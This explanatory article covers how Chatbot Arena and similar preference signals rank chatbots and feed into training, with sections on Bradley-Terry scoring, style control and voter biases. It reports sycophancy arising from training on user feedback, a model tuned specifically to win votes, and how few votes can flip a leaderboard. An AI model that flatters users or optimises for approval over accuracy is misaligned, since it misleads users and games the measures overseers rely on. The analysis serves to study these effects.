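# Chatbot Arena, user-preference metrics and engagement optimisation in chatbot training

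## What are preference leaderboards, post-training and engagement metrics?

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. The best known is Arena, a free public website that opened in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads the replies of two models whose names are hidden, and picks the one they prefer. Companies that build chatbots follow these rankings closely and collect similar signals inside their own products, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two drafts, and records of who keeps chatting and who comes back. They use these signals to decide which version of a model to release, and sometimes to train the model.

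In the spring of 2024, an Arena visitor asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that begin with a or t. One answer opened with "What an intriguing inquiry!", addressed the visitor as "Adept Thinker", described atoms drifting into "tumultuous, aimless arrangements" and ended with a cheerful sign-off. The other began with a drier definition and finished with thermodynamic equilibrium and the arrow of time. The visitor voted for the cheerful answer. The site revealed only after the vote that Meta's Llama 3 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Arena calls such a contest a battle, and this one appears in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), an analysis by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site.

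Both answers broke the rule. GPT-4-Turbo's explanation broke it fourteen times. Llama 3's broke it eight times, plus another eighteen in the greeting and sign-off, so which model followed the instruction better depends on whether those parts count. The visitor may not have counted and may simply have enjoyed the tone. A preference vote records only the choice, not the reason. LMSYS did find that Llama 3's answers were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', and that these traits appeared slightly more often in the battles it won.

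### Where Arena came from

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, with collaborators at Stanford and UC San Diego. New chatbots were coming out every week and nobody had a good way to compare them. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the launch post of 3 May, presented a first ranking with chess-style ratings. By its own count, Arena had gathered about 4,700 valid votes in roughly a week.

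The usual test of a language model was, and largely still is, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice exams or mathematics problems. These tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the research paper that followed the launch post, gave three reasons why they fall short for chatbots. The questions are closed, while people use chatbots for open-ended conversation. A fixed set can also leak into the text developers train their models on, so a high score may reflect memory. And many requests have no single right answer. For example, two quite different itineraries for a weekend in Lille can both be good.

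Chatbot Arena lets the public write the questions and judge the answers. Thousands of strangers won't share a grading scheme, so voters only choose which of two answers is better, or select "tie" or "both are bad". Arena then uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, to turn the votes into a score for each AI model. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

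To test whether amateurs judge well enough, Chiang and colleagues gave randomly chosen battles to Berkeley graduate students, who did not know which model was which and spent three to five minutes checking each pair of answers with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time, so the crowd did somewhat worse than a second careful reader would have. The researchers attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This is decent evidence for the votes in general, although it comes from only two match-ups, both between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model. In a later conference presentation, Chiang and colleagues described human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric", which is a much bigger claim than that voters usually agree with graduate students.

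Chatbot Arena grew from a university project into a company. In September 2024 it moved to its own website as LMArena, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said it was time for the project to "graduate and stand on its own". The following April the founders set up a company, named in SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) as Arena Intelligence Inc. LMArena promised to stay neutral and conceded that it had not fully worked out a business model, but expected AI companies to want reliable evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue of its paid evaluation service at $100 million. LMArena was renamed Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than five million monthly users.

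Arena also uses visitors' votes for more than the public ranking. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company tests models before their release and shares some of its users' feedback with developers to help them build better models.

### How post-training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that point it can continue a document, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape how the model answers people. The standard process has three steps.

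The first is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the examples for ChatGPT come from people or existing models. This teaches the model how an assistant generally responds, but writing ideal answers is slow, and a person can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either.

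So developers collect comparisons, and from these they train a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward, as an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Suppose that answers A and B to the same prompt receive rewards r(A) and r(B). The usual assumption is that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

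Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers train the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. If raters preferred the cheerful account of entropy, its reward goes up relative to the dry one. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but Arena uses it to estimate one strength for each AI model, while a reward model scores each answer. Developers build a reward model because, after training on enough comparisons, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

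The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The chatbot answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the chatbot's behaviour from changing too much during this step. No person reads the answers at this stage. If raters slightly preferred confident or flattering answers, the reward model will probably favour them too, and reinforcement learning can then amplify that preference over a vast number of answers.

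In practice the reward combines several components. OpenAI weighs whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights matter a great deal, because a model can improve on one component while getting worse on another.

User preference also matters after training, when a company decides which model to release. Before a wide release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares results. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company could therefore keep every user signal out of its training reward and still move towards what users click on, by releasing whichever candidate does best in the test. This selection moves models in the same direction as training on those signals, but more slowly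 and less precisely, because the company is choosing among a handful of finished models.

### Votes, ratings and behaviour

OpenAI's list covers the three families of signal that developers use. They differ in who supplies them and in what they miss.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference votes | Arena visitors, paid raters, users who see two drafts in a product | Right after reading both answers | Errors the voter did not check, most safety problems, all later effects |
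| One-click ratings | The few users who bother to press thumbs up or down | After one answer, often the last in a conversation | Nearly all other answers, and how a different answer would have done |
| Behaviour: continuing, returning, time spent | Every user, usually without intending it as feedback | During the conversation and over the following days or weeks | Why the person stayed or came back |

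Arena's voters are volunteers. Its founders expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and their prompts reflect this. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that around 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. More than a thousand prompts were just a greeting such as "hi there". Chatbots' replies to "hi there" barely differ, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles. Some may have preferred one reply, while others may have clicked without much thought. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) separates careless votes from arbitrary ones, where the voter tries but the answers are too close to call, and notes that the two often look identical in the data. It also describes a worse possibility, that some people vote deliberately to lift a particular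 model.

One-click ratings come from real use, which is a considerable advantage over ratings from a testing site, but they are very rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of one coding assistant rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total. The rated answers are also not a fair sample. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper by Meta's engineers, reports that users tend to skip the button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when they get a concrete answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up ends up favouring long answers over useful questions. Users also press it at the end of a conversation, while saying thank you and good night, which leads the model to favour flattery.

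Ratings may have a further weakness that votes largely escape. A thumbs-down judges a response against the user's own standards, and those can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked Arena votes on models that had not changed. Across fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. The study did not cover thumbs ratings, but it would be surprising if they were unaffected. A company that saw its approval rate fall could conclude that an unchanged model had got worse.

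Behavioural data is not scarce in the way ratings are, because everyone who uses a product produces it. Companies combine it into engagement metrics, such as how many people use the product, how often they return and how long they stay. These metrics are hard to interpret, because a further message can mean that the answer was fascinating or that it was wrong and the user is trying again. The text of the message helps somewhat. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the feedback in people's follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. The models improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

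Votes and ratings measure what a person prefers at the moment of choosing, and engagement metrics measure what brings the person back. Neither measures what the person would endorse after a month of reflection, having seen the consequences, and companies have no feedback button that collects this later judgement. The three will usually agree for a question about entropy, but they may differ for advice about whether to leave a marriage.

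### Goodhart's law and the case against preference metrics

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Birchtree's blog post *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks* applies a soft-drink example to chatbots. Given a single sip of two colas, people tend to choose the sweeter one. The sip test is fine as a rough check on a new recipe, because a drink that most people spit out will fail it. But if a company makes fifty recipes a year and always keeps the winner, the recipes get sweeter and the sip scores keep rising, and eventually nobody can finish a can. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The sip test still measures the same thing, but the recipes have become so sweet that a good sip no longer means a good drink.

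The argument that chatbots are heading the same way depends on five linked claims. Each needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if any one claim is wrong.

1. Voters reward more than quality. The greeting battles make this plausible, but they are a tiny part of the data, and the graduate students mostly agreed with the crowd.

2. Developers tune their models towards votes. At least one did. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that was, in a statement from LMArena quoted by Willison (2025), "a customized model to optimize for human preference". One entry on a leaderboard does not establish how common the practice is, or how much of it reaches the models that the public uses.

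3. Training on user signals makes models agreeable, to the point of sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. OpenAI blamed user feedback in part when it withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, though it had changed several other things at the same time.

4. Agreeable models raise engagement. In a set of chat logs that included some extremely heavy users, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and it could easily run the other way: people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be the ones who turn it romantic.

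5. Higher engagement can harm users. Usage figures cannot settle this one. Somebody who studies with a chatbot every evening and somebody who cannot put it down may look exactly alike in them, so the evidence has to come from what happens to people outside the chat.

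## How does Arena turn votes into a score, and what does the score measure?

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, many of which voters never compared because Arena had retired one model before the other came out. Simply counting wins would also overrate models that mostly faced weak opponents. Arena therefore needs a way to place all 427 models on one scale using only the battles that took place.

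### From votes to strengths

The Bradley-Terry model does this by giving each AI model a single strength, usually written ξ. The formula is the one that reward models use, with strengths in place of rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξA − ξB)).

The rule is easier to follow in odds, because odds multiply. Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, which is odds of 16 to 9, and B does equally well against C. The odds of A beating C are then 16 × 16 to 9 × 9, or 256 to 81, which is a 76% chance. Arena can calculate this even if A and C have never met, but only by assuming that one number per model is enough. That assumption causes problems when voters want different things.

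Arena finds the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. Each battle supplies one row of data: +1 for one model, −1 for its opponent, 0 for all the others, and a result h, which is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. For any trial set of strengths, the formula gives a probability p that the first model wins. The computer adjusts the strengths until the following quantity, added up over all battles, is as small as possible:

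−[h ln p + (1 − h) ln(1 − p)].

A result with a 95% probability under the strengths adds only 0.05 to the total. An upset with a 5% probability adds 3.0, so surprising votes influence the strengths most.

A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as Chiang and colleagues explained in December 2023. A voter who finds both answers useless can click "both are bad", but this can't push both models down, because each battle bears only on the difference between them. Arena scores are therefore relative, and a leaderboard of 427 chatbots would look much the same whether they were all mediocre or all superb.

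Arena draws some pairs of models more often than others, because votes on close or rarely tested match-ups are more informative than further votes on lopsided ones. Before fitting the scores, Chiang and colleagues also corrected for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair. A vote on a pair drawn ten times as often therefore counts a tenth as much. The correction matters because, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Bradley-Terry rankings are accurate only when models have similar numbers of comparisons. The ranking code that LMArena later published also reweights the data to treat models with few battles fairly.

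### What a gap in points means

The fitted strengths are small decimals. To make them look like chess ratings, Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000, after switching from powers of e to powers of 10:

Arena score = 1,000 + 400 × ξ / ln 10.

This changes no rank and no probability. In points, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap / 400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, because 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64.

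| Gap in points | Stronger model's share of votes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | First against second, 22 November 2026 |
| 15 | 52% | First against tenth, early September 2026 |
| 26 | 54% | First against tenth, 22 November 2026 |
| 100 | 64% | |
| 222 | 78% | First against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, 22 November 2026 |
| 400 | 91% | |

The top models' scores differ very little. In the first week of September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 and all of the top ten scored at least 1,492. By 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 and the tenth model had 1,501. Someone who compared those two models on ten prompts, with no ties, would prefer the tenth model on most of the prompts about 28% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had lost three points since September and dropped to sixth,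 because five newer models now scored higher.

These shares count each tie as half a win, and ties are common. In mid-November the leading model had 4,273 votes on the Arena board, but only 3,309 on the version Arena computes without ties. Other top models show a similar drop of about a quarter. A 54% share therefore means roughly 41 wins, 25 ties and 34 losses in every hundred battles. Leaving out ties also widens the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36.

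Each score comes with a confidence interval, because a different batch of visitors would have produced slightly different scores. Arena used to estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing votes at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and refitting the strengths many times to see how far each score moves. The founding paper preferred a formula called the sandwich estimator, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry assumption is not quite true. LMArena's published code also calculates its intervals by formula, which is much faster than bootstrapping.

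The interval narrows slowly as votes accumulate. The mid-November leader scored 1,526 ± 10. The model in second place had nearly five times as many votes, and its interval was half as wide. Arena uses these intervals to work out a rank spread, the best and worst place each model could plausibly hold. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The leader's spread ran from 1st to 3rd, while the model listed tenth could have been anywhere from 4th to 21st, so its listed rank is too precise for most purposes.

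In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by deleting five votes or by reversing three. They chose these votes by searching for the most influential ones, and random changes barely disturbed the ranking as a whole. Across their datasets, it took on average thirteen times as many changes to put one model clearly above another once they took the intervals into account. When two models are nearly level, a handful of votes will decide which comes first, so their order shouldn't be treated as meaningful.

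None of this accounts for errors that voters share. If most visitors overlook the same kind of mistake, another million votes will narrow the interval but won't correct the resulting error in the score.

### Why Arena gave up chess ratings

People still call Arena scores Elo ratings, after the chess system on which Arena ran for its first months. Elo updates a player's rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

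The constant K sets how fast ratings move. A player facing an opponent rated 100 points higher has an expected result of 0.36. If K is 32 and the player wins, they gain 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points. The newest games count most, which makes sense for people, who improve with practice and decline with age.

A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve or decline. Chiang and colleagues found that Elo ratings were unstable, and they could not find a value of K that kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly. For a while they shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the results. In December 2023 they switched to the Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the result.

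The new method assumes that models stay the same, but companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Arena had been pooling votes on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When the team separated them for the new fit, the older version scored 1,201 and the newer one 1,152, a gap that means the older version would be expected to win about 57% of votes between the two. The team could not tell at first whether voters preferred the older version or whether the voters and the competing models had changed in between. They then put the March version back into battles, and it still did well in about 1,000 new votes.

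### What happens when voters disagree

Suppose three models compete, and 60 of every 100 voters bring programming questions while 40 want help with writing.

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 programmers | A | B | C |
| 40 writers | B | C | A |

Model A beats model B by 60 votes to 40, and beats model C by the same margin. B beats C by 100 votes to 0. Averaged over each model's two match-ups, A gets 60% of the votes, B gets 70% and C gets 20%.

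If Arena held equal numbers of all three match-ups, the Bradley-Terry fit would put B first, about 53 points ahead of A. By the usual formula, B should then get 58% of the votes against A, but it actually gets 40%. Removing C from the leaderboard leaves only the match-up between A and B, and A then leads by 70 points, even though neither model has changed and no voter has changed their mind about them.

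The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average chance of beating the others. Logistic regression gives the same ranking when every pair of models carries equal weight. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and with equal weights a model with a higher fitted strength always has more predicted wins, so the order of the strengths matches the order of the average win rates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) established this link for reward models, which also learn from people who want different things, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applied it to leaderboards.

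The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, as it does here with A, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known failures. Still, a company choosing one chatbot for everyone might sensibly pick B, because forty voters think A is the worst of the three and nobody thinks that of B. It is harder to defend letting C's presence decide between A and B. On the real leaderboard, the set of rivals changes whenever a company enters a new model or Arena retires an old one. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing a single influential model could reorder many of the others, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects to retirements for a similar reason.

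A model's score depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the mix of rivals. In the example, A takes first place only if more than two-thirds of the voters are programmers. Chiang and colleagues found that results varied widely by topic when they compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, an older Meta model, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but 53% of those on film recommendations, so the two models would score almost equally on a leaderboard full of film questions. Each figure comes from thirty prompts, but the difference is too large to be noise.

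A vote also doesn't record how much the answer mattered. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises students. A minority of them have low incomes and badly need to hear about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for such students. Most students would slightly prefer an answer without that information. Pooled votes favour the majority's mild preference, even if the minority stands to lose far more.

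### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among the voters, but they are volunteers, and nobody samples them to match the public or any product's customers. In the data behind the founding paper, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The topics were varied. Automatic clustering sorted the prompts into 600 groups, the largest of which held about 1% of them.

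Arena (2026) classed 3.1 million of the 9.2 million votes counted by 22 November, about a third, under software and IT. Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point on those prompts, compared with seven points overall. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts met its standard.

The kind of conversation Arena samples has also changed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned 10% of visitors' chats with a single model of their choice into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena has counted the votes from these battles since May. The new battles include the earlier conversation, and they involve longer and harder requests and more coding. That probably brings the data closer to ordinary use, but a 2026 score is now based on a different mix of tasks from a 2024 score.

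In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the logistic regression. The regression then estimates the effect of being on the left, for example, separately from the model's score, so the score no longer includes that advantage. Style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way.

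### What the crowd can judge

Hurried or arbitrary votes pull every contest towards 50%, so the Arena scale probably understates real differences in quality while usually keeping the order right. In the founding paper, Berkeley graduate students agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time, but they could favour the stronger model by a wider margin. Arena visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a small Llama 2 model in 81% of the sampled battles, while the two students who checked the same answers preferred it in 89% and 87%. On the Arena scale, the crowd's figure implies a lead of roughly 250 points, and the students' figures imply 330 to 370. GPT-4-Turbo's match-up with GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

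All of those models are now very old, and the stronger model in each comparison was much stronger. Telling apart two of today's leading models is a different task, because both answers will usually look competent and it may take an expert to find the remaining errors. The agreement rates from early 2024 don't show how well visitors do that.

Arena's method has several strengths for comparing chatbots on everyday requests. People keep writing new prompts, so a developer cannot simply train a model on a fixed set of test answers. Voting is blind, and Arena excludes votes on models the visitor picked by name, which reduces the influence of famous brands. Arena also collects far more votes than any panel of experts could supply. And some qualities, such as whether a joke is funny or a letter sounds right, have no better judge than the person who asked.

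The weaknesses come mostly from the timing of the vote. Few visitors to a free website will check the answers as carefully as the graduate students did. A visitor can vote for a program before using it for real work, or for a legal letter before the other side has replied. If the program later loses data or the letter ruins the case, the visitor can't go back and change the vote.

Long conversations are also rare. In the founding data the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most people asked one thing and voted. In mid-November 2026 only 605 of the leading model's 4,273 votes appeared on Arena's board for conversations of more than one turn, and the model's score there had an interval of ± 25 points. A model that forgets what the user said twenty messages ago, or becomes tiresome over a week, would lose very little in the main ranking.

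In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Besides votes, this leaderboard uses what people do during a session, such as whether they download the finished file, object to the work or ask for another attempt.

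## What do voters reward besides a correct answer?

In August 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place on Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five places above GPT-4-Turbo. People who followed the rankings had not expected such a small model near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter post whose author read through the battles, gives two reasons: GPT-4o-mini broke its answers into lists and short lines, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusing a harmless request is a failure, but it is harder to say whether the lists made the answers better or only made them look better.

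### Style control step by step

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how many votes length and formatting win. The method starts by counting four things in each answer: tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, list items and bold passages. For each feature f, Arena then compares the two answers in a battle:

z = (fA − fB) / (fA + fB).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. Arena rescales each z so that its standard deviation, the typical size of a difference, is one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gains one term per feature:

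P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξA − ξB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4)).

The same logistic regression fits the four weights γ and the strengths ξ together. When two answers have the same length and formatting, the extra terms are zero and the prediction depends only on the strengths. A style-controlled score therefore estimates how a model would do if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponent's.

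LMSYS published these weights. The last column converts those in the first into Arena points.

| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with length alone, or formatting alone | Value in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | 43 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 4 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 | 3 |

If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation should win about 56% of the votes. That advantage is worth 43 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. Formatting matters much less once the regression includes length. The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031, because long answers tend to contain more lists and voters were mostly responding to length, or to something else that long answers have.

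The length weight comes mainly from variation within each model's answers. The regression already gives every model a strength, so if a model always writes at length and usually wins, its wins could be due to either its strength or the length of its answers. The informative battles are those in which a model wrote more than usual relative to its opponent and won more often than usual. The regression then applies this weight to differences between models, so a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals' loses about 43 points.

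Adjusting for style changed some models' rankings substantially in 2024. Models could share a rank when their confidence intervals overlapped. Hard prompts are a separate category of more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
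| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS also listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change. Controlling for length alone lifted Claude 3 Opus only from sixteenth to fourteenth, while controlling for formatting alone lifted it to eighth. Length generally has the largest weight, but plain formatting seems to have hurt this model's rank more than length did.

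Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But in August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers built from web searches, so it returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while it studied those effects.

### Ten models from the same starting point

Commercial chatbots are hard to compare because they differ in almost everything. In autumn 2026, Huang and colleagues removed some of these differences by giving ten AI agents the same NVIDIA model, which had not yet had any post-training. Each agent had six days to train its copy into a chatbot. People then compared the results blind, online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. NVIDIA's own finished version of the model was included as a reference.

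The researchers had 795 votes after excluding battles with web search and votes that were hasty or otherwise suspect. Style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 points to 208. It raised the lowest-rated model, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained, by 91 points, though that model stayed last. It lowered the best of the ten, trained by GPT-6 Astra, by 66 points and NVIDIA's version by 88, which erased the 21-point lead NVIDIA's version had held over the Astra-trained model.

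The rank correlation between a model's median answer length and its uncontrolled rating was 0.78, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by length and by rating gave the same order. In individual battles, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

With only ten models, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The observed 0.78 exceeds that, but by the usual approximation the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to above 0.9. The ratings also correlated at 0.73 with progress on twelve tests of capability, so we can't tell from these data whether length or ability better predicted a model's rating.

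Length still had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings after style control, which is meant to remove the effect of length. The most likely explanation is that many of the short answers really were worse. A fifth of the DeepSeek-trained model's answers had fewer than 150 characters. Another model, trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning that voters couldn't see, and the site then had to force it to give a final answer. Voters who rejected such answers may simply have wanted more help.

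The style weights were unstable. In the first round, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger weights than length (0.17), whose interval included zero. The agents then received their models' battles and trained for another three days, and people voted again. This time length had a weight of 0.39 and bold text had none. Some of the change may be real, because the models and prompts had changed. But length, lists and bold text tend to occur together, and separating their effects reliably takes far more than a thousand votes.

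In the second round, the DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its gap behind NVIDIA's version, after style control, shrank from 207 points to 35. Either the longer answers were also more useful, or voters liked something about them that the four style features didn't capture. Another model gained 98 points with answers of the same length as before, and the Astra-trained model kept its place after its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

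### Tone, emoji and waiting time

Voters also tended to prefer answers with a positive tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to sort Arena answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers (enthusiastic and very cheerful) beat neutral answers 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Ordinary friendly answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time.

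Those are raw win rates, and cheerful answers may also have been longer or have come from stronger models. The researchers therefore added tone and emoji to style control. The order stayed mostly the same, with a weight of 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. The weight on length was much larger, at 0.238. The extra adjustment still lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok 3 and the Llama 4 variant that Meta had tuned for human preference, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

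Emoji had almost no effect on votes when tone and length were held equal (their weight was −0.004), which doesn't support the popular idea that they win votes. Warmth wasn't always an advantage either. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them and preferred the answer that did.

Voters may even reward slower answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that interrupts people's ordinary chats to ask them to choose between two answers. Its users also preferred longer and better-formatted answers. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Answers that took longer to load also tended to get more votes. Scale AI suggests that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but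 allows that something else may explain the correlation. An obvious possibility is that models that reason for longer before answering are slower and sometimes right more often.

None of these regressions includes confidence or agreement with the user. Chen and colleagues instructed their classifier to ignore what the user had written, so it could not distinguish a cheerful correction from cheerful agreement. If voters favour answers that sound certain or take their side, style control removes that advantage from the score only where it coincides with length, formatting or tone.

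### Errors that voters miss

Berkeley's graduate students found that Arena voters sometimes overlooked factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this more directly by deliberately adding flaws to answers and asking crowd workers, experts and language models to judge them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A false date is harder to notice than a grammatical mistake because the reader has to know or look up the correct one.

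Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of those disputed votes, the voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer placed it correctly.

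Surge has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells AI companies evaluations and training data from its own paid raters. The two examples are persuasive as examples, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If the reviewers considered only votes with a winner, they disagreed with the crowd slightly more often than they would have by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the graduate students' much higher agreement. If ties counted as separate verdicts, considerable disagreement is normal.

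For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired and trained annotators to compare chatbots' replies in difficult social situations, with the same kind of four-way choice: A, B, both good or both poor. All three annotators agreed on 39% of the samples and two of the three on another 53%, so two annotators picked at random would disagree about 43% of the time. The task was more subjective than checking a cake pan, but the annotators had training and written guidelines, and Surge's figure is not very far from theirs.

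Surge also says that voters skim for two seconds and click, and some certainly do. RSI Arena rejected 23% of votes in the first round and 9% in the second, some of them because the voter hadn't taken enough time to read both answers. The same voters passed 100 of 102 first-round attention checks, in which one of the two answers was off-topic, so most people in that study were reading. But an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a misplaced film quotation, and even a careful reader will miss that error if they don't know the film.

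People are best at catching mistakes when they already know the answer, and some Arena visitors do ask questions they can answer themselves. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" in their Arena data. But most people ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer. Style control doesn't correct for the mistakes they miss, because it doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If a false answer and a true one are equally fluent and have the same length and formatting, the adjustment leaves the vote unchanged.

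### Is style part of quality?

For many requests, formatting makes an answer more useful, and Surge is wrong to treat it as a trick. Someone resetting a router will find numbered steps easier to follow than a solid paragraph, so a voter has good reason to prefer them. A longer answer may also contain a warning that the shorter one left out. In such cases, style control subtracts something that users were right to want.

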